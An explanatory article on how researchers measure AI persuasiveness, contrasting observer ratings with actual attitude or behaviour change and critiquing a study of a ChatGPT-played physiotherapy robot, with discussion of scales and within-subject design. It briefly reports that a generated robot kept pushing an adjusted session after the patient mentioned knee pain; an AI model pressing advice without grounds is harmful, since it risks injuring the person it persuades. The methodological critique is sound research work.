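# Perceived and actual persuasiveness: what observer ratings of AI persuasion can and cannot show

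## What is the difference between seeming persuasive and persuading someone?

A persuasiveness rating is a person's judgement, usually on a numbered scale, of how convincing a message or speaker is. Researchers who study persuasive chatbots and robots often write or generate a dialogue in which an agent tries to persuade someone, then ask readers how convincing the agent was. Their ratings measure *perceived persuasiveness*, which health communication researchers call perceived message effectiveness. *Actual persuasiveness* is the change in attitude, intention or behaviour that a message causes, compared with what would have happened without it.

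*Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. In the study, ChatGPT plays a robot that comes to take a reluctant elderly patient to physiotherapy. The robot sympathises, mentions the benefits and offers to make the session easier. An observer then reads the exchange and marks agreement or disagreement with one sentence: "If I were in this position, I would have been convinced by the robot." Even if the observer agrees completely, no patient has gone to physiotherapy, because the patient is fictional. The researchers also fixed the patient's lines in advance, so the refusals come in the same order however well the robot argues. Vonschallen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only perceived persuasiveness and cannot tell whether the robot would have persuaded anyone.

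### What counts as persuading someone

The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe defines persuasion as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication", where the other person has some measure of freedom. Druckman (2022) adopts that wording in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, a review of the political science literature. An attempt has to succeed to count as persuasion. LibreTexts' *What is Persuasion?*, an open textbook chapter, points out that "I tried to persuade her, but I failed" makes sense and "I persuaded her, but I failed" does not. The definition also excludes force and requires a change in the mind of the person addressed. An observer's good opinion of the attempt meets none of these conditions.

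Success needs a comparison, though. A patient who listens to the robot and then goes to physiotherapy may have been going anyway. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, handle this by giving each person two potential outcomes: what the person does after receiving the message, and what the same person would do without it. Actual persuasiveness is the difference between them, averaged over people:

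*actual persuasiveness = average outcome with the message − average outcome without it*

The outcome can be a score on an attitude scale or a plain yes or no, such as attending a session. For yes-or-no outcomes Jun and Lee add a second quantity, the persuasion rate. It is the share of people who act with the message among those who would not have acted without it. If P₁ is the proportion who act with the message and P₀ the proportion who act without it, then

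*persuasion rate = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − P₀)*

The division takes out the people who were already going to act. Jun and Lee describe counting them as "preaching to the converted".

Researchers can never see both outcomes for one person, because the same patient cannot both hear and not hear the robot on the same morning. They usually get around this with random assignment, in which chance alone decides who gets the message. The people who get no message, or an irrelevant one, form the control group. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in age, health, stubbornness and everything else, so the control group's results can stand in for what the others would have done without the message. Comparing the same people before and after a message is weaker, because a knee may heal between the two measurements and researchers would wrongly credit the robot.

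### When the better-rated message moves fewer people

In a hypothetical experiment, 3,000 reluctant patients are randomly split into three groups of 1,000. The first group gets message A, a warm and eloquent appeal about health and independence. The second gets message B, a flatly worded offer to move the session to the afternoon and walk there together. The third gets only a greeting. A separate panel of observers reads both messages and rates them from 1 to 7.

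| | Average rating | Patients who attend | Difference from control | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting only (control) | – | 400 of 1,000 | – | – |
| Message A | 5.6 | 460 of 1,000 | 6 points | 10% |
| Message B | 4.7 | 550 of 1,000 | 15 points | 25% |

The panel prefers A, but B gets more than twice as many extra patients to the session. Both results can hold because the observers were judging an appeal, while the patients were deciding whether to attend. This pattern is plausible, since O'Keefe found in a 2018 review that ratings of expected persuasiveness were about as accurate as a coin toss at picking the more effective message.

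Without the control group, the result for A would look much better than it is. Attendance was 46% with A, compared with 40% with just a greeting. The meaning of a gain also depends on the starting point. If 80% of the patients would have gone anyway, a rise of 15 points would mean that the message had persuaded three quarters of the rest.

The persuasion rates in the table assume that the message puts nobody off, an assumption Jun and Lee state openly. It may not hold for an insistent robot. Message A's gain of 60 patients could be the net result of winning over 80 and offending 20 who would otherwise have gone. The average effect would still be 6 points, but the message would have persuaded 80 of the 600 holdouts, about 13%.

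The example also shows the two basic ways of arranging a comparison. The observers read both messages in a *within-subject design*, where each participant judges every version, so a generous rater is generous to all of them. The patients took part in a *between-subject design*, where each person is randomly given only one version. A rating study can use either design. A within-subject design is much harder to use in a study of real decisions, because a patient whom message A has already persuaded is no longer a fair test of message B.

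A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities go together. Values near 1 mean that high goes with high, values near −1 mean that high goes with low, and values near 0 mean that there is no straight-line relation. The correlation between ratings and effects can differ depending on whether it is computed across people or across messages. Suppose the patients had rated the messages too, and those who gave high ratings were also the most likely to attend, perhaps because they were half willing to begin with. That would be a positive *individual-level correlation*, computed across people. The *message-level correlation*, computed across messages, would still be negative, because A has the higher rating and the smaller effect. Somebody choosing between A and B needs the message-level correlation.

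### From a rating to a lasting change

Studies of persuasion measure quite different things, and it helps to put them in order of distance from a lasting change in what someone does. For the physiotherapy patient they would be:

1. A rating: someone finds the robot convincing.
2. An attitude: the patient thinks better of physiotherapy than before.
3. An intention: the patient plans to go.
4. A one-off behaviour: the patient goes today.
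5. A lasting behaviour: the patient is still going in three months.

A message can succeed at one point in this order and fail at the next. Druckman (2021), the working-paper version of the same review, describes an experiment by Druckman and Bolsen in which people read arguments for or against carbon nanotubes, a material with possible uses in energy. The arguments shifted attitudes with or without a supporting scientific fact, but they shifted people's intention to use the material only when the fact was included, apparently because it made people surer of their view. Levine and Kline, whose work on climate messages Druckman also discusses, found that warnings about health or food supply raised support for clean energy policy, while warnings of that type made people less likely to do things like join a climate group. They argue that talk of losses also reminds people how little time and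 money they have to spare.

Conversations with AI can produce the same split between attitudes and behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants who talked with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than a control group. But the effects on signing and on attitudes were uncorrelated. How much people learned from the conversation was associated only with attitude change.

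However, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared effect sizes within 317 studies covering 22 ways of varying a message, and found that messages' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Measuring attitudes may therefore often be enough for someone who only wants to know which of two messages works better, though the petition result is a reason for caution about extending this to AI conversations. The finding does not support using ratings, because all three outcomes are measured in the person the agent is trying to persuade, while a rating is an opinion about the message.

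How long persuasion lasts is a separate question, and research has not settled it. Druckman cites one conclusion that most persuasion effects fade quickly and another that media can have durable effects on opinion. A single measurement taken right after a conversation cannot show whether its effect will last.

Research summaries can easily blur the difference between seeming persuasive and persuading someone. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that studies in its field measured persuasion by attitude change, intention, compliance, policy support and perceived effectiveness. It used the outcome from each study that was closest to a real change in belief or behaviour, and warned that perceived effectiveness may overstate success because people give agreeable answers or respond to a hypothetical situation. This rule is sensible, but it cannot help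 with a study that collected only ratings.

### Three substitutions

A rating study can depart from actual persuasion in three separate ways:

- An observer takes the place of the recipient.
- An opinion about the message takes the place of a change in the person.
- An imagined choice takes the place of one with consequences.

The physiotherapy study differs from a test of actual persuasion in three ways. Its raters, whose average age was 36, judged pleas meant for a reluctant elderly patient. They reported how convincing the robot seemed, but the study did not measure their own views on attending before and after. They could also agree that they "would have been convinced" without doing anything, whereas the patient would have to get up and go.

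Thomas, Masthoff and Oren (2019), in *Can I Influence You?*, asked people to rate messages about healthy eating on items such as "This message will cause changes in my behavior." The raters could plausibly be recipients of such messages, but a forecast about one's own behaviour is still an opinion, and the study did not check what they ate. Another item in the same questionnaire concerned the message's potential to influence "user behavior", so a change of one or two words can turn a prediction about oneself into a guess about other people.

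A study can also make only the last substitution. A researcher might randomly assign smokers to see an advertisement or nothing, then ask whether they would take a place on a course for quitting if someone offered one. The people answering are those the advertisement is meant to persuade, and the control group lets the researcher attribute a difference in their answers to the advertisement, but the offer is imaginary.

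*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured persuasion by real donations to charity. An AI model and a professional canvassing firm each tried to get people to give, and the share who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI. This figure compares the AI with professionals, so it doesn't show how much the AI increased giving compared with no appeal at all.

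Ratings don't necessarily measure persuasion, even when they come from the recipients themselves. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) recorded both participants' opinions of a robot they had interacted with and whether they complied, and it still reports signs of a possible gap between the two.

### Why researchers use ratings

Thomas and colleagues give three reasons why actual persuasiveness is hard to measure. The most practical is the effort required. A rating takes seconds, but testing whether a message changes what people eat may require food diaries, which are tiresome to keep and often unreliable. A study with many versions of a message also needs many willing participants.

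They also point out that outside events interfere. For example, the weather affects whether people cycle to work, whatever a transport app tells them. This is a weaker reason than it looks, because random assignment means that rain falls on both groups alike. Rain makes the effect harder to detect but doesn't favour either message. The remedy is to recruit more participants, so this objection is another form of the cost argument.

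The ethical reason for relying on ratings is harder to overcome. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a real classroom, where pupils in the control group might miss messages that would have helped them study. A persuasive robot could also harm the people who do receive its messages. In some of the dialogues that Vonschallen and colleagues generated, the robot kept recommending an adjusted session after the patient mentioned knee pain, though nobody had told it that exercise would help. Readers can judge such a reply without anyone risking injury by following it.

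## How do observers rate the persuasiveness of a conversational agent?

The physiotherapy study shows how researchers can turn a chatbot's output into a persuasiveness score. Vonschallen and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent seems more persuasive when it has more information about its own role, the patient or the situation. They needed dialogues that differed in little besides this information, people to read them, and a question to ask those readers.

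### Writing half of a conversation

Vonschallen and colleagues fixed the patient's lines and let ChatGPT-3.5 write the robot's, whereas most earlier experiments on persuasive agents fix what the agent says and look at how different people respond. Every scenario has five messages from the robot and four from the patient. After the robot's greeting, the patient says they are not in the mood for physiotherapy, then that they are still not up for it, then that their knee hurts, and finally that they seem to be coming down with flu. The objections become more serious because the researchers also wanted to see whether the robot would stop trying to persuade the patient when it should.

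Every prompt gave ChatGPT the robot's role and its goal of persuading. To some prompts the researchers added further information:

- *Self-knowledge* was a personality for the robot: expressive, assertive or both.
- *User knowledge* was the patient's age (85) and past profession (administrative assistant).
- *Context knowledge* was the time of day (10 a.m.) and a long paragraph on the benefits of physiotherapy.

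The robot existed only as text, and ChatGPT wrote its facial expression and speed of speech in brackets. The researchers corrected the brackets where ChatGPT had not followed the format, but did not change the words. They generated each scenario once, in a separate chat, with the model's randomness set low.

This produced 14 scenarios, and the researchers sorted 295 passages from these scenarios by type of persuasion. The robot mostly sympathised and talked about the benefits of physiotherapy. In the baseline dialogue, which had no added information, it told the patient that such days are normal, mentioned recovery and asked what was wrong. When it heard about the knee, it suggested that the physiotherapist might adjust the session. When it heard about the flu, it recommended rest and a new appointment. In all 14 scenarios, the robot stopped trying to persuade the patient at that point.

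Some of the added information made little difference to what the robot said. The time of day changed only the greeting, although an expressive personality produced livelier facial expressions and more enthusiasm. The paragraph on the benefits of physiotherapy made some arguments more detailed, but the robot brought up benefits in 13 of the 14 scenarios anyway, presumably because ChatGPT had learned about them in training. The context-knowledge prompt was therefore a weak test of whether context matters.

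### Twenty-five messages, eight statements each

Twenty-seven people in Switzerland, some of them students, rated five of the scenarios in July 2024: the baseline and four others with, respectively, an expressive personality, an expressive and assertive personality, full user knowledge, and full context knowledge. Each observer read all five in random order. The researchers chose this within-subject design partly to get more information from a small sample.

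After each of the robot's messages, the observers rated their agreement with eight statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Four statements were about assertiveness, three were about expressiveness, and only one, about being convinced "in this position", was about persuasiveness. The researchers kept the list short because each observer had to complete it 25 times. Even so, each observer made 200 judgements, and the survey took 58 minutes on average. The 27 observers produced 675 persuasiveness ratings.

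Vonschallen and colleagues predicted that extra information would make the robot seem more assertive and expressive, which would in turn make it seem more convincing. They estimated the strength of each link in this chain as a standardised coefficient, β. This is the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation and everything else in the model stays the same.

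The link from perceived assertiveness to perceived persuasiveness was strong (β = 0.735). The link from perceived expressiveness was much weaker (β = 0.175). An *indirect effect* is the part of a prompt's effect that runs through these two impressions, and it comes from multiplying along each route and adding the results:

*indirect effect = (effect on assertiveness × 0.735) + (effect on expressiveness × 0.175)*

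For a prompted personality, the indirect effect through the two impressions is 0.323 × 0.735 + 0.288 × 0.175 = 0.288. The *direct effect* is the effect that remains after accounting for those impressions.

| Added to the prompt | Effect on perceived assertiveness | Effect on perceived expressiveness | Indirect effect on perceived persuasiveness | Direct effect on perceived persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
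| Personality | 0.323 | 0.288 | 0.288 | −0.025* |
| Age and past profession | 0.137 | 0.115 | 0.121 | −0.064* |
| Time of day and benefits | 0.075* | −0.006* | 0.054* | 0.016* |

*\* Not statistically significant.*

The researchers concluded that a personality and information about the patient made the robot seem more persuasive, while information about the context did not. The conclusion about personality looks reasonable for these dialogues, but the contrast between user and context knowledge is less well supported. Adding the direct and indirect effects gives a total of 0.057 for user knowledge and 0.070 for context knowledge, a very small difference that favours context. These sums are rough, and one of the reported numbers may be a misprint, because the p-value for the direct effect of user knowledge (0.516) looks too high for an effect of that size compared with the other two. Even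 so, a significant indirect effect does not by itself show that observers found the robot more convincing overall.

Vonschallen and colleagues report coefficients but not the average rating of each dialogue. Without those averages, a positive coefficient could equally mean that observers found one robot convincing and another unconvincing, or that they found both unconvincing, one a little less so.

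### Convinced of what?

The researchers acknowledge that they measured only perceived persuasiveness, but the item has problems even as a measure of how persuasive the robot *seemed*.

The clearest problem is the final message, in which the robot tells a patient with flu to rest. Two observers could understand this message in the same way and still choose opposite ends of the scale for "I would have been convinced". One might agree because the advice to stay in bed is sensible, while the other might disagree because the robot no longer gives any reason to go to physiotherapy. The final messages account for 135 of the 675 ratings.

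In two of the five scenarios, one with full user knowledge and one with full context knowledge, the robot offered the patient an alternative well before the flu, as early as its third message. The researchers' coding scheme describes such a reply as the agent ceasing to persuade, and gives the example of the robot with user knowledge telling the patient that it is all right not to feel like it today. Counting these two messages, the robot was not trying to get the patient to physiotherapy in at least 7 of the 25 messages that people rated for persuasiveness.

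The first message has a different problem, because the patient has not refused yet. In the baseline scenario, it contains a greeting, a mention of the session and a question about how the patient feels. An observer who reports being convinced by this would probably have gone to the session anyway.

The user-knowledge scenario is also the only one of the 14 in which the robot never mentions the benefits of physiotherapy. Oddly, observers still rated this robot as slightly more assertive than the baseline robot. This may be because messages score higher on the assertiveness statements if they are clear and have an "appropriate" level of assertiveness. A robot that plainly accepts a refusal could do well on both.

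The patient's fixed replies cause another problem. The robot often asks what is wrong. A real patient might answer, but the fictional one moves on to the next objection. In the baseline scenario, the robot offers to find a way to make the session more manageable, and the patient repeats the refusal. When the robot later suggests adjusting the session to suit the knee, the patient brings up the flu without saying whether an adjustment would help.

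Fixed replies ensure that one version doesn't get higher ratings because its patient was easier to deal with. They also let researchers compare how different prompts affect the model's response to the same refusal. But persuasion in conversation depends a lot on finding out the other person's objection and responding to it, and these dialogues can show only the first of these.

The phrase "in this position" meant that the observers had to imagine themselves as the patient without knowing the patient's age, which Vonschallen and colleagues list as a limitation. All the observers had had physiotherapy, and 26 of the 27 described the experience as rather positive or very positive. Including past experience of physiotherapy did not improve the researchers' statistical model, but with no bad experiences in the sample, they had little chance of detecting a difference.

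Reluctant patients might rank the versions of the robot differently from favourable observers. Someone who dreads physiotherapy may resent a firm nudge that someone who likes it may welcome. This would be a bigger problem than favourable observers giving every robot an extra point, which wouldn't affect the comparison between versions. We can't tell from the ratings whether the rankings would differ, because nobody who dreads physiotherapy took part.

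### Assertive, or just good?

The strongest association in the study, 0.735 between assertiveness and persuasiveness, partly reflects how the researchers worded their questions. They measured assertiveness by asking whether a message was clear and direct, decisive, appropriately assertive, and motivating. Because the robot's only task was to motivate the patient, an observer who agrees that "The message is motivating" has come close to saying that it is convincing. The two scores would therefore rise together even if assertiveness in the ordinary sense had no effect.

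Vonschallen and colleagues adapted this scale from *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021), which had a quite different purpose. Participants imagined that a robot needed them to move out of its way, for example so that it could clean a train station, and said whether they would move. The questions about the robot's power included who had the most control over the situation and who had asserted themselves. The researchers expected commands and threats to get more compliance than polite requests but to be less acceptable.

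Their questions allow for a robot that is both assertive and unpleasant, but the adapted scale leaves very little room for one. A rude order might score well for being clear and decisive, but it would lose points for not being motivating or appropriate. The expressiveness statements also favour appropriateness, since all three are about whether the robot's expression is "adequate". They measure whether the expression suits the message, so a robot with a neutral face could get full marks.

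The same observer responded to all eight statements about a message at the same time, so anyone who liked a message could have rated it higher on everything. The researchers compared models that swapped the predictors and outcomes, and these fitted no better. This is some evidence about the order of the links, but it doesn't rule out a general impression behind all the answers. The observers had also read an explanation of assertiveness and expressiveness before they started, so they knew which qualities the researchers were interested in.

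It seems safe to say that when observers thought a message was clear, decisive, motivating and well judged, they usually also thought it would have convinced them. This does not show that a robot should be more forceful with patients. Vonschallen and colleagues write in the abstract that "persuasiveness improved" when information about the patient was available. A reader who takes this literally will think that patients were persuaded, but the ratings came from observers.

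### Are the dialogues what they should be?

The findings about user and context knowledge also depend on matching each dialogue to the right label. In the text of their February 2026 preprint, the researchers labelled scenario 7 as user knowledge and scenario 10 as context knowledge, but these labels are reversed in their table of prompts. They corrected the text in the version published in April to match the table, so scenario 7 is context knowledge and scenario 10 is user knowledge.

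The table was almost certainly right. Elsewhere in the preprint, the researchers identify scenario 10 as one in which the robot knew that the patient was 85. The coefficients are also the same in both versions, so the mistake was probably confined to one sentence. If the analysis contained the same mistake, the results for user and context knowledge would have to be swapped, and the significant effect would be for knowledge of the time of day and the benefits of physiotherapy. Ruling that out completely would require checking the data and code.

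Each prompt had only one dialogue, and ChatGPT might have written a different one another time. The researchers therefore generated each of the five scenarios 100 more times and compared the wording with the originals. They used a similarity score that gives more weight to distinctive words, where 1 would mean the same mix of words. New dialogues from ChatGPT-3.5 scored between 0.644 and 0.730, and those from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored between 0.558 and 0.693. A bare prompt about persuading people scored 0.296.

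This shows that the vocabulary was fairly stable. It doesn't show that observers would have given the new dialogues similar ratings, because a robot can use much the same words to insist on a session and to let the patient off. The same team has since studied what an agent's knowledge does in online interactions, in Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues' *Knowledge is power?*

### Nine statements instead of one

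A single item can't separate the different things people might mean by "convincing". Thomas and colleagues tried to separate them. They collected 60 items from 15 earlier papers, most of which did not report how anyone had built or checked the scales. After removing duplicates and rewording what was left, they asked 92 people to rate messages about healthy eating. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. The result was a scale of nine statements in three groups:

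- *Effectiveness* is about the reader, for example whether the message will change the reader's own behaviour.
- *Quality* is about whether the message is accurate, trustworthy and true.
- *Capability* is about whether the message has the potential to change, influence or inspire "users".

The groups turned out to matter, because a message could do well on one and badly on another. These are the average ratings from 1 to 7:

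| Message | Effectiveness | Quality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nutritionist recommends a daily calorie log | 3.56 | 5.45 | 4.90 |
| You want to eat healthily, so you are committed to reading labels | 3.93 | 5.32 | 4.80 |
| Cutting out sugar, white flour and soft drinks helps you lose weight | 3.74 | 4.73 | 4.51 |
| You committed earlier to eating vegetables with every serving | 3.76 | 4.43 | 4.42 |
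| A college football star suggests a high-protein diet | 2.71 | 3.76 | 4.42 |

People gave the nutritionist's advice the highest score for quality, but on average they did not expect it to change their behavior. Measuring only credibility would have made the advice look successful. The physiotherapy item is closest to effectiveness because observers rate their own reaction, though in someone else's situation.

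All five messages also scored higher on capability than on effectiveness, as did all five messages about email security in a second study by Thomas and colleagues. People may think that others are easier to influence than they are themselves. A simpler explanation is that it is easier to agree that something "has the potential" to change behaviour than that it will. The capability and effectiveness items differ in both whose behaviour they describe and how strong a claim they make, so the scores can't show which explanation is right.

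The second study tested the scale's validity with 573 ratings from 134 people. Thomas and colleagues found that the nine statements fell into the same three groups as before, which is useful evidence and more than most of the earlier papers provided. However, it shows how the answers relate to each other, and a scale can pass this test without predicting anyone's behaviour. The researchers also say they still need to check whether people give the same answers a few days later.

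The second study also suggests that ratings may not carry over from one topic to another. In the healthy eating study, the message that appealed to the reader's existing commitment had the highest overall score, 4.68. The email security message that used the same type of argument had the lowest, 3.84. Each type of argument had only one message per topic, so the difference could come from the topic or just from the wording.

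### Putting the rater into the conversation

Researchers can also let people talk to the agent. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people in the United States role-played short chats with a chatbot. In one scenario, the participant has high blood pressure and has decided to eat better, but now intends to have a large fast-food meal. The participant tells the chatbot this, and GPT-4o replies with a sentence or two of advice.

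The chatbot gave advice in one of three styles. The direct version said what the person should and should not do. The polite version made a suggestion. The third used what Cox and colleagues call verbal leakage, in which the chatbot appeared to let a critical remark slip out, hesitated, and then corrected itself. Each participant got only one style but went through two scenarios, one about their own life and one about society, such as whether to fly or take the train. Afterwards they rated how persuasive, effective, convincing and compelling the message was.

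On a scale from 1 to 7, the polite chatbot had the highest average persuasiveness rating, 3.44, followed by verbal leakage at 3.00 and the direct style at 2.62. Cox and colleagues had expected verbal leakage to come first. They correctly call politeness the most persuasive style relative to the others, but even its average was below the midpoint of 4. Some participants found the polite chatbot bland, and one expected to forget the message.

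Cox and colleagues also asked participants to describe how the reply had affected their intention. One researcher sorted the answers without knowing which chatbot each participant had talked to. A change of plan appeared in 33% of answers for the polite chatbot, 22% for the verbal leakage chatbot and 11% for the direct one. This order matches the ratings and slightly supports them, although both measures came from the same people in the same imaginary situation.

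Taking part in the chat probably brings out reactions that an observer would miss. One participant said the direct chatbot made them want to watch television just to spite it, even though they knew it was right. An observer reading someone else's conversation has less reason to feel bossed around.

The researchers still assigned the participants their intentions. They told participants to want the fast-food meal, but in the same instructions they said that the character had already decided to eat more healthily. A participant who then gave up the burger may have done so because the chatbot was persuasive or because the story implied that ending. The study also had no control group without advice, so the 33% does not measure how many people the polite chatbot persuaded.

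The comparison between styles is more reliable, because each participant was randomly assigned a chatbot. But the chatbots differed in more than tone. Cox and colleagues told the direct chatbot that it did not need to give reasons, while the other two were free to do so. The polite chatbot sometimes pointed out that a meal would be healthier or a journey would produce less carbon. Cox and colleagues did this to have a blunt style for comparison, and they note that participants mostly commented on the style. But some participants also found the direct replies too brief, and part of the polite chatbot's lead may have come from its reasons.

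## What is gained and lost when every rater judges every version?

Cox and colleagues recruited 158 people to compare three chatbot styles, and each person encountered only one. Vonschallen and colleagues could compare five dialogues with 27 observers because each observer read all five. They cite high statistical power as an advantage of this within-subject design. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

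### Where the extra power comes from

In a between-subject design, luck partly determines which robot gets the generous observers. Subtracting one of an observer's ratings from the other in a within-subject design removes the effect of that generosity. *Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976) gives this as the general reason for preferring such designs.

The size of the advantage depends on how consistent people are. Let σ be the standard deviation of the ratings of one version, meaning their typical distance from the average, and assume that it is the same for both versions. The variance is the standard deviation squared. If *n* people rate version A and another *n* people rate version B, each group's average has a variance of σ²/*n*. The variances of two independent averages add up, so

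*variance of the difference, one version each = 2σ²/n*

If *m* people rate both versions, each person supplies a difference, A minus B. The variance of that difference is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between one person's two ratings. Averaging over *m* people gives

*variance of the difference, both versions each = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/m*

The two designs are equally precise when *n* = *m*/(1 − ρ). The between-subject design needs two groups of *n*, so it takes 2/(1 − ρ) times as many people in total. The factor of 2 comes from each person in the within-subject design giving two ratings, which halves the number of people needed even if the two ratings are uncorrelated.

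The square root of the variance of the difference is its *standard error*, roughly how far chance typically moves the estimate from the true value. At the usual 5% significance level, a study has 80% power when the true difference is about 2.8 times the standard error. For a true difference of 0.4σ, the between-subject design therefore needs 2 × 2.8²/0.4², or about 98 people per group.

| Correlation between one person's two ratings | People needed if each judges both versions | People needed if each judges one | Ratio |
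|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 196 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 196 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 196 | 10 |

Real surveys can produce savings of this size. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, repeated a well-known experiment on public spending, in which people support "assistance to the poor" more than "welfare". Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reanalysed data from 453 people who answered both wordings. In people's first answers alone, the word "welfare" lowered support by 0.289 on a three-point scale (standard error 0.070). With both answers, the estimate was 0.278 (standard error 0.033). Matching that precision with one answer per person would take about four and a half times as many people, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56.

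Vonschallen and colleagues had good reason to make the same choice. If they had split their 27 observers over five dialogues, each dialogue would have had five or six readers. The study could then have reliably detected only differences of about 1.7σ or more between two dialogues, which is over 2.5 points on a seven-point scale if σ is 1.5. When all 27 observers read all five dialogues and ρ is 0.5, the smallest detectable difference falls to about 0.54σ, or 0.8 points.

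### What more raters cannot buy

The calculation so far is about two particular texts. Vonschallen and colleagues wanted to know more generally whether ChatGPT is more persuasive when it has certain information. ChatGPT could have written many dialogues from the same prompt, some more convincing than others, but the observers read only one of them.

Suppose that the average ratings of dialogues from the same prompt vary with a standard deviation ω, and that a study uses *k* dialogues per condition. The variance of the difference between two conditions now has two parts:

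*variance of the difference = 2ω²/k + 2σ²(1 − ρ)/m*

Recruiting more raters shrinks only the second part. If ω is 0.4 scale points and each condition has one dialogue, the standard error can't fall below √(2 × 0.4²), or about 0.57, even with infinitely many raters. The true difference between the conditions would have to be about 1.6 points for the study to have 80% power. More dialogues help much more than more raters, as these figures show for σ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5:

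| Raters | Dialogues per condition | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 2,700 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 27 | 10 | 0.34 |

Each of the 27 raters in the last row can read one dialogue per condition, drawn at random from the ten, so no rater has to read ten times as much.

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades and mostly ignored it. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) point out that researchers routinely use particular stimuli to represent a whole category, such as photographs of particular Black and white people in a study of racial attitudes, but seldom take into account that they could have picked others. The blog post *stimuli as fixed effect fallacy* (2012) explains that the standard analysis treats the participants as a sample from a larger population but the stimuli as the only ones of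 interest. A significant result then suggests that new participants would respond similarly to the same photographs, but is much weaker evidence about responses to new photographs. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2016), Judd, Westfall and Kenny cover designs and power for experiments that sample both participants and stimuli.

In the physiotherapy study, user knowledge and context knowledge each had one dialogue, and personality had two from different prompts. Even if we count the two personality dialogues as draws from the same category, the standard error of their difference from the baseline can't fall below about 0.49 when ω is 0.4. All three comparisons use the same single baseline dialogue, so if ChatGPT happened to write an unusually weak one, every kind of knowledge would look helpful.

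The 0.4 is only an illustration. The real figure can't be estimated from the ratings, because the observers never saw two dialogues from the same prompt. Vonschallen and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for the similarity between one person's ratings, and got similar results from a second type of model that grouped the messages by scenario. Neither model can separate the effect of the robot's access to the patient's age and profession from the effect of the one dialogue in which it had that access.

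There is some reason to think ω isn't zero. The robot with full user knowledge and the robot with full context knowledge both offered the patient an alternative early, but at the same stage a robot with both kinds of knowledge strongly recommended going. The combination may have caused this difference, but chance could also explain it. Observers could easily rate a robot that gives up early and one that persists half a point apart.

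If the researchers had generated their 100 extra versions of each scenario before the survey, each observer could have read a different version from each prompt without spending more time reading.

Researchers who test health campaigns already do something like this. *Reliable, valid and efficient evaluation of media messages* (Kim and Cappella, 2019) describes a protocol for testing large numbers of messages, partly so that a single message doesn't have to represent a category. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* explains that each person from the campaign's target population rates a random set of messages in random order, and the researchers then rank all the messages.

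The protocol needs few ratings of each message. Kim and Cappella's analysis of studies with adult smokers suggests that 25 is a fair balance between accuracy and efficiency. If σ is 1.5, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.3, which is small enough to tell strong messages from weak ones but too large to rank two similar ones. Vonschallen and colleagues had 27 ratings of each message, so they had enough observers by this standard, but they had too few dialogues.

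### When one dialogue changes the rating of the next

Greenwald names three ways that seeing several versions can affect the results. People get practice at the task, they become sensitive to what the researcher is varying, and the effects of one version carry over to the next. Raters could also get bored or tired in a survey that takes an hour.

The usual precaution is to randomise the order, as Vonschallen and colleagues did. This stops any one dialogue from always coming last, but it doesn't remove every kind of carryover. Liu and Zhang work out what else has to be true when there are two versions. Half the participants see a plain robot and then an eloquent one, and the other half see them the other way round. The first ratings give a fair estimate of the difference, because nobody has seen anything else yet. The second ratings also contain carryover. The *carryover gap* is the average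 change that the plain robot causes in the eloquent robot's rating, minus the average change that the eloquent robot causes in the plain robot's rating. Pooling the first and second ratings gives

*pooled difference = true difference + half the carryover gap*

If boredom takes half a point off whichever robot comes second, both robots are affected equally and the comparison is still fair. But suppose the eloquent robot gains 0.3 points when it follows the plain one, and the plain robot loses 0.5 points when it follows the eloquent one. The gap between these two effects is 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8 points. Each robot comes second for half the raters, so the study overstates the difference between the robots by half the gap, or 0.4 points. Balancing the order doesn't prevent this error because both effects push the average ratings apart. Raters who want to seem consistent would make the study understate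 the difference, because they would keep their second rating close to their first.

Researchers often test for a carryover gap and pool the data if they don't find one. Liu and Zhang show that this is unsafe because, under mild conditions, the test has less power than a test of the main effect that uses only the first ratings. In data from the welfare experiment, they subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen "welfare" first. The test did not detect this artificial carryover, even though it shrank the pooled effect by more than a third, from 0.278 to about 0.178. They recommend that researchers instead argue from the subject matter that the gap should be small, and report how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

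It would be hard to check for carryover in the physiotherapy study. Five dialogues can be read in 120 orders, and the study had 27 observers, so at least 93 orders never occurred. Comparing only the first dialogue each observer read would avoid carryover, but it would leave five or six observers per dialogue again.

Observers may also guess what the researchers expect. In this study they already knew that assertiveness and expressiveness mattered, and only the robot changed between dialogues. An observer who noticed that one robot was much livelier than the last could have guessed that the researchers expected it to do better, and rated it higher to be helpful. The results don't show that anyone did this. But someone who read only one dialogue would have nothing to compare it with, so even with the same guidelines they would find it harder to guess which version the researchers favour.

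### Side by side or one at a time

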